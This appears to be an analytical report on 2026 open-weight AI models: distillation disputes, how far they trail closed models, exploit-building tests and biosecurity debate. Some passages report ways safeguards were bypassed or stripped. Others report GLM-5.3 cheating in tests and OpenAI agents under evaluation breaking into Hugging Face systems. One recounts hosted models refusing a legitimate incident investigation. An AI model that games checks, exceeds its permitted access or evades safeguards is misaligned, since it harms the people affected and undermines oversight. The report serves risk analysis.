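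How much distillation still matters depends partly on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's ability. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that this makes distillation more useful, because a follower can have a leader's model grade its own model's attempts. Lambert disagrees. He says a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and paying a closed model to grade them all would be very slow and expensive. He adds that researchers who train models on recorded reasoning have often found that the strongest model isn't the best teacher. He thinks distillation gains a follower a few months in a particular field, such as a type of programming. He also argues that if distillation were enough, every developer could easily catch up with K3 by training on its outputs.

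A delay at Z.ai suggests that distillation still matters a good deal. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. This is a single anonymous source, but such safeguards would be unlikely to delay a model that didn't depend on distillation.

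### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, five days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the White House accused the company of using Anthropic's Claude Fable model to create K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the accusation on social media. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew about the distillation.

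A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in fifteen days would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). If his dates are right, Fable can have contributed almost nothing to K3's pre-training. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Fable's answers at a late stage, because distillation needs so little data. The dates are also irrelevant to the charge that Moonshot used older Claude models.

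China's Commerce Ministry said the US had no evidence and was applying a double standard, since American companies also distil Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). The ministry has some support on the second point, because Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for Inkling, according to Fortune. But K2.5 is an open-weight model, and Anthropic's complaint is about secret use of a closed model through fake accounts. Like the ministry, independent researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence, and they also cited K3's technical innovations.

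The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Anthropic said it identified the company by matching data attached to the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed another 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It says that over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some for training.

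Taken together, this is fairly strong evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, even though Anthropic competes with Moonshot and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs. It doesn't support the White House's specific claim, because Anthropic's account of Moonshot names its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

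Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Claude's answers improved K3, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over the same three months, more than six times Moonshot's total, yet Lambert and Brand ranked Moonshot's models above Alibaba's. Some of those exchanges may have gone into later models. In September, three US security agencies, including the NSA, called distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop.

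### Why a company publishes something so expensive

A developer that publishes its weights loses some sales, because customers can run the model themselves or buy access from another host. A follower loses less than a leader, because few customers will pay top prices for the fourth- or fifth-best closed model. Many will try a free model that is nearly as good as the best.

Some companies build products on open models. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work, Fortune reports. In mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter is a misleading guide to the whole market, since most people who use Claude get it elsewhere. Still, it would have been hard to attract these users with a little-known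 closed model.

The developer can also keep selling access. Moonshot sells access to K3 for less than a third of the $50 per million tokens written that Fable costs, while other companies host the model on chips that Moonshot lacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing a model's weights lets its developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have invested in. He thinks export controls make open release more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain it.

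Other publishers make their money from products that people buy along with a model. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more companies run their own models. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers. Lambert sees Alibaba's small Qwen models as a wildly successful way to draw developers to its cloud. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service and designed Inkling with fine-tuning in mind. For these companies, a free model is partly advertising, and it can pay for itself without being the best in the world.

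Publication may also help with recruitment, because researchers at closed companies can seldom show outsiders what they built. DeepSeek's staff are known around the world for methods that their rivals now use. That recognition could matter a lot to a company that pays half of what OpenAI does, but its effect on hiring is hard to measure.

Chinese policy also favours open release. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. The government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services, and free models make this cheaper. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other, because factories adopt the models cheaply and their use generates real-world data. Stanford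 HAI found that government support played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open-weight models, but was not the only cause and might not last.

### Why some companies stop

These motives can weaken quickly. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that open models protect privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve with outside developers' help. Meta later discussed abandoning its largest open-weight model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for a closed one, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. By early 2026, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed. It then said it would "eventually" offer open versions, and has since released Muse Spark Open and the smaller Muse Glimmer.

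Alibaba also wavered. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that the company was moving towards closed releases. In July, around the time of Xi's speech, Alibaba announced that its next large Qwen model would be open-weight, which Lambert called a big change. The timing suggests that politics had some influence, although K3's success that same week would also have given Alibaba a commercial reason. Baidu had cited DeepSeek as a motive when it switched to open weights in 2025.

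The commercial case for closing a model gets stronger as the model improves, because customers will pay more for it and the developer loses more income to hosts that offer it more cheaply. Rising training costs add to the pressure, since shareholders may accept indirect benefits as the return on a $20 million training run but not on a billion-dollar one. A company can also use a licence to partly close a model. Brand says MiniMax, which listed on the stock market in January, has made its licences more and more restrictive. Tencent, by contrast, released its latest Hunyuan model under a standard open-source licence, after older licences that barred anyone in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea from using its models.

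### How many organisations could make a near-frontier release

The low count in the table includes only developers with a strong recent model and secure funding. The high count adds companies that have the money or the experience but have not yet shown both in a near-frontier model, or that trail the leaders of their group.

| Group | In both counts | Only in the high count | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
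| Leading US laboratories | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | None | 4 |
| Other large US companies | Amazon, Meta | Microsoft, Nvidia | 2–4 |
| Chinese companies | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | ByteDance, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi, Meituan, Baidu | 4–10 |
| Smaller, public and academic developers | None | Mistral, Thinking Machines | 0–2 |
| **Total** | | | **10–20** |

Fifteen is a reasonable central estimate. The uncertainty is greatest for the Chinese companies, whose progress depends on foreign chips and American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says they have long relied on both. If both became much harder to get, several of the six in the high count would probably fall behind. Most of them could keep up if they can repeat Meituan's success with Chinese chips.

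Counting these organisations separately also overstates their independence. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan all own stakes in Moonshot, and a change in Chinese government policy could affect all ten Chinese companies at once.

The count covers only developers that could train such a model from scratch. Many more could start from published weights and skip pre-training, as Cursor did. Lambert expects that companies could very likely match the best closed models at a specialised task by fine-tuning K3 for it. Far more than twenty organisations may therefore be able to publish a model that is near-frontier in a narrow field.

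## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In 2026, the best open-weight models have usually reached a given level of ability two to seven months after the first closed model did. This lag tends to be short on general tests of knowledge and programming, and longer on lengthy tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network. British and American government agencies now measure the lag.

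### How to measure a lag

A researcher chooses a test as the measure of ability, takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the dates:

**Lag = date of the open-weight release − date a closed model first reached the same score**

Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones for major releases since 2024, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

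| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The measured lag depends on which dates the researcher uses. Moonshot already offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days. Sources can also disagree about when a model was released. For example, Raschka's figures date the release of Claude Fable 5 to 9 June, but the Moonshot employee who denied distilling Fable gave 1 July.

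The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, so the best one available was 93 days behind. An average over every day of the year will therefore be higher than an average over release days alone.

These figures all measure how long ago closed models first reached a level of ability that open-weight models have since matched. People who have to prepare would rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, which on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. If open and closed models improved at the same steady rate, the wait would equal the past lag, but it could easily be longer this time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than expected from an earlier trend. Tighter controls on chips and distillation may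 also slow Chinese developers.

### General ability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for the year so far and found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This increase is little evidence that the gap is widening, because the first average covers nearly three years and the second only five months.

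For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Benchmark scores vary by chance, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been longer, at six months.

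The measured gap depends on the rule used to match open models with closed ones, as Kimi K2.6 shows. Moonshot published K2.6 on 20 April. Its best-estimate score is 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five months before K2.6, in November. The margin of error on K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a rule that allows for that margin can match it with much newer closed models.

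The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2, published on 16 June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI used a method developed for human examinations, which estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each question is at the same time. The chance that a model solves a task is:

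**P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

A model with ability equal to a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, which gave each model one overall score. On CAISI's scale, scoring 400 points higher multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model that scores 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time.

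Z.ai itself estimated a much smaller gap. It placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

### Hacking ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares open and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest called for at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's open-weight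 V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking.

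AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure is less certain because AISI has only a few simulated networks, and a model can stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

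In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Closed models had reached 171 by October. This estimate of the lag is higher than AISI's but doesn't contradict it, because it counts back from October. Counting from August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, would shorten the lag by about two months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

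A lag in months can hide a very large difference on the hardest tasks. In general ability, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best hacking models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of the skill. This is plausible, but the test results alone can't confirm it.

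Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5, a lag within AISI's earlier range. By then, both open-weight and closed models had become much better at hacking.

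### Why the estimates differ

Researchers have measured GLM-5.2 in several ways, and how far it appears to trail closed models depends on the test. The lowest independent estimate of the gap comes from the website *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's main index of general ability.

| Test | Closed model at the same level | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
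| AISI's 70 narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's 32-step network | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The same website puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro 2.2 months behind closed models, the shortest lag it records, although DeepSeek estimated three to six months. The site's longest recorded lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

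The spread exists partly because developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, for instance by training it on similar questions. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks. CAISI's percentages for GLM-5.2 and three closed models fit that explanation.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
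|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The near-equal scores in mathematics and science prove little because every model is close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a better one to stand out. The two programming tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on the public test and 36 on the private one, PortBench. Tuning to the public test could account for much of the difference between these gaps, but PortBench is also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

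Long tasks widen the gap because a model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose one model succeeds at 99% of steps and another at 95%. They look almost equal on single steps, but the first would complete 32 steps in a row 72% of the time and the second only 19%. Real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

A model's scores also depend on how testers set it up. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, to check that a faulty installation wasn't lowering the scores.

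These estimates leave out models that closed developers have not released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Epoch AI can only rank models with enough public results. The closed developers' technical lead is therefore probably longer than the published lags. But an unreleased model gives defenders outside the laboratory extra time only if the developer lets them use it.

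### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time defenders have before a closed model's ability appears in an open-weight model. During that time, they can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in software. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
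|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected defenders access |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, a closed model nearly as good at hacking |
| August | Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 as a hosted service but holds back the weights |
| By 17 September | GLM-5.3's weights are public, and CAISI publishes an assessment of its hacking ability |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of K3.1 Pro |

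The window opened on 7 April for the defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as the model that closed it, at most 163 days later. But they work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. The window had almost certainly closed by 4 November, 211 days after it opened, because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview's successor in AISI's tests. The defenders therefore had between five and seven months, and they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

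Most other defenders had less time because they couldn't use Mythos Preview in April. Later that month they could use GPT-5.5, which completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in two of ten runs in AISI's tests, compared with three for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But attackers can also use a widely available model if they get past its safeguards. Axios judged that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

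If a hosted model is poorly guarded, the head start can end before its weights are released. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. But in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Low prices may shorten the window further. In AISI's July tests, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A weaker model may sometimes succeed after many attempts, even if it looks months behind when testers give every model the same number of tries.

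Defenders also need part of the window to deliver repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. A defender who finds a flaw in the last week of the window may therefore be too late to protect anyone.

### What the lag leaves out about harm

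A model that matches Mythos Preview on a test won't necessarily cause the damage people feared from Mythos Preview. AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. Attackers also need more than a working exploit. In the Firefox example, they would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

According to Epoch AI, sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is weak evidence about open release, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 behind its own safeguards. GLM-5.3 is a better test because its weights were released. More than a month after that release, Lambert saw little public sign of change and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April.

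A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. The disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders who use better models to search for flaws also produce more disclosures.

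## Harms and benefits once a powerful model is public

In tests, open-weight models can now build working attacks on widely used software for about $1,000 each. There is much less public evidence that criminals use them this way. In biology, people still disagree about whether a model's advice would enable a beginner to complete the laboratory work. The evidence of benefits is also uneven. One company has described in detail how an open-weight model helped it investigate a break-in, but the claims that open release helps safety research, protects privacy and spreads power are supported mostly by argument.

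### Turning repairs into attacks

Developers of open-source software often publish the fix for a flaw before users receive it. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. An attacker can study the fix, work out what the flaw was, and attack people who don't have the update yet. Until recently, this took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model.

Ament and colleagues tested whether Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could develop a working attack on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without a click or a download.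 An attacker with that access could steal saved passwords and log in to some services as the victim.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline copy of the target and run early trials. Spread over six versions, that is more than $16,000 each. The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, who might struggle to pay for the preparation. But a criminal group would need to do the preparation only once, and could then share or sell the result.

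The same approach failed against Google Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 more on the attempt. They find this only slightly reassuring, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, and Moonshot has since published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

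The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, and none of the hosts, including Z.ai itself, blocked them. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. A host's power to refuse requests therefore adds little protection if the host uses it badly.

Closed models already had this ability. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and another 8 from 21 Windows kernel patches without access to the source code. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some after the company turned off their safeguards. We can't use these results to rank the models against GLM-5.3, because Anthropic counted patches and Epoch AI counted whole versions of the browser. But they show that the marginal risk of GLM-5.3 lies mainly in who can use the ability. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos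 Preview, and Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude's.

GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Abdullahi gives Z.ai's own figures for three tests.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

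On these figures, GLM-5.3 is at least as good as the closed model for a defender who only wants to find flaws, while an attacker would still prefer the closed model. That slightly favors open release. But the Firefox attacks show that a model can score lower on attack tests and still be capable enough to do damage.

### What criminals are known to have done

In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the refusals in GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious AI tools or stolen accounts could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2 to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the forum discussions, said that much of the AI-made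 malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. He said this before Z.ai released the next model, GLM-5.3.

The attacks of October 2026 are harder to interpret. After the disclosure of PHP2Shell, a flaw in the web programming language PHP, attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) connects the attacks to Chinese hackers, but that doesn't establish whether they used an AI model, let alone an open-weight one.

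Some of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks involved a closed model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two Anthropic reports, one on criminals who used its models to break into networks and one on an espionage campaign that AI largely ran. Anthropic could write these reports because it can see what its customers ask for. No company has such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that an attacker could work there "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Investigators may learn from seized computers, leaked chats or traces in malware, but they will miss a lot. A small number of known cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

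Commentators also disagree about how much a capable model changes for criminals. Lambert expects existing trends to accelerate, with no sudden jump in risk, partly because a working exploit is only one step in a crime. An attacker also has to reach victims, stay hidden and make money. Saxe replies, in effect, that a privately run agent could help with most of those steps, and that no single step holds criminals back. Test results slightly favour Saxe's view. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete attacks with several stages. But no test includes the last steps, such as laundering a ransom.

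Extra work is another form of harm. After the wave of disclosures in October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. Lambert sees this as a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing software. The repairs still cost money, and organisations that never use AI pay some of it.

### The biology dispute

Some researchers fear that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models and refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

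That result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the answers. A better test would compare how many beginners succeed at harmless laboratory work with a model and how many succeed with only a search engine. The model's knowledge hardly matters if both groups fail at the same physical steps, but it matters a great deal if it helps people notice and correct their mistakes.

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Frank expects the physical steps of a biological attack to be the obstacle. An attacker needs a laboratory, equipment, materials and skills that come only from practice. Suppliers control some purchases, companies that make DNA can screen orders, and the authorities may notice the preparations. Frank adds that closed models can give much of the same written help, and that foreign open-weight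 models would remain available whatever the United States did. He therefore wants Congress to strengthen biological security directly.

Frank is right that text is not a weapon, but of the obstacles he lists, lack of practical skill is the one a model is most likely to reduce. A model that can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong does some of the work of an experienced colleague. It can't supply materials or get an order past a screening system. Whether his point about closed models holds depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that the testers couldn't finish that part of the evaluation, but the research group Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

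Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that defences against a biological attack take years to build. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and much of the world waited longer for doses. If defences take that long, a government can't wait for the first misuse of a published model before it starts to prepare.

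Frank and Amodei could therefore both be right, because one argues about how likely an attack is and the other about how long a response would take. They also disagree about who should have to prove their case. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) supports restrictions only where there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk. It notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, called the real-world effect of AI on pathogen development unclear. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, cite the same series' warning that future open-weight models will probably help moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. The two statements are compatible because the first describes the evidence in 2025 and the second is a forecast.

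AI Frontiers also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". The Firefox experiments have made that claim out of date for software. The claim is harder to check in biology, where waiting for strong proof is risky because the clearest proof would be an attack. Both sides support at least one measure. Petropoulos and colleagues, like Frank, call for stricter screening of DNA orders, which would help whether an attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

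### When nobody is watching

People routinely remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Petropoulos and colleagues count thousands of versions on Hugging Face that were altered to remove refusals. Hundreds derive from gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety tests.

These numbers measure how easily safeguards can be removed, but not what people do with the models afterwards. Some users want a model that will write violent fiction or analyse a computer virus. Outsiders can rarely check how people use these models, because private copies run without a host's monitoring. Outside developers now offer some replacement safeguards, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images. Operators don't have to install them.

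A model may also do something its operator never asked for. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. Someone is there to notice this in a test, but it would be more worrying if an agent kept working after its operator had lost control of it or disappeared.

The clearest real case of AI agents acting without direction involved closed models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. They gained administrator control in some areas, including the ability to change private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day, warned Hugging Face and began to contain it.

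Keeping a model closed did not prevent the July attack, and OpenAI took about six days to notice it. But once OpenAI looked, its records identified the source, and it controlled the computers on which the agents ran. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy holds the records and controls the computers. If that person were careless or hostile, Hugging Face might never have learned where the attack came from. This is a reasonable inference from the July case, but it is unproven.

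### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

The best-documented benefit of open weights comes from Hugging Face's response to the same attack. Before anyone there knew that OpenAI was responsible, the company had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first gave the log to leading closed models through their hosted services. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the first model they tried came from a leading American AI company.

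The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the log and the credentials in it never left the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The team reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

Using AI saved the time, and a closed model might have been just as quick if it had accepted the log. Open weights made it possible to do the analysis that week and keep the data private. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so it has an interest in the story, but its account is fair. The company says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that, as far as it knew then, the attacker might have used an open-weight model.

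OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved organisations special access to its models for cyber defence. Such programmes solve the problem of refusals only for companies that join before an attack, and members may still have to send stolen credentials to an outside firm. Hugging Face advises testing a model and having it ready to run before an attack, which is easier for a company with spare servers than for a small charity.

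### Research, prices and privacy

A hosted service gives a safety researcher only a model's answers. With the weights, the researcher can also inspect the model's internal values as it runs, change them, and see how the answers change. AI Frontiers argues that auditors can use this access to look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to slip security holes into code or repeat foreign propaganda. Petropoulos and colleagues, who want stricter rules for release, also count independent research as a benefit. Neither estimates how many faults researchers have found that they would have missed without the weights. Researchers also don't always need the newest model, because they can study many questions about how models work on older or smaller ones.

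Price differences are easier to measure. Axios put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its American rivals. Frank reports that the company Lindy moved its AI assistant from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that one start-up founder cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Both examples are anecdotes from an advocate of open models. A lower price is also a real saving only if the cheaper model does the job as well.

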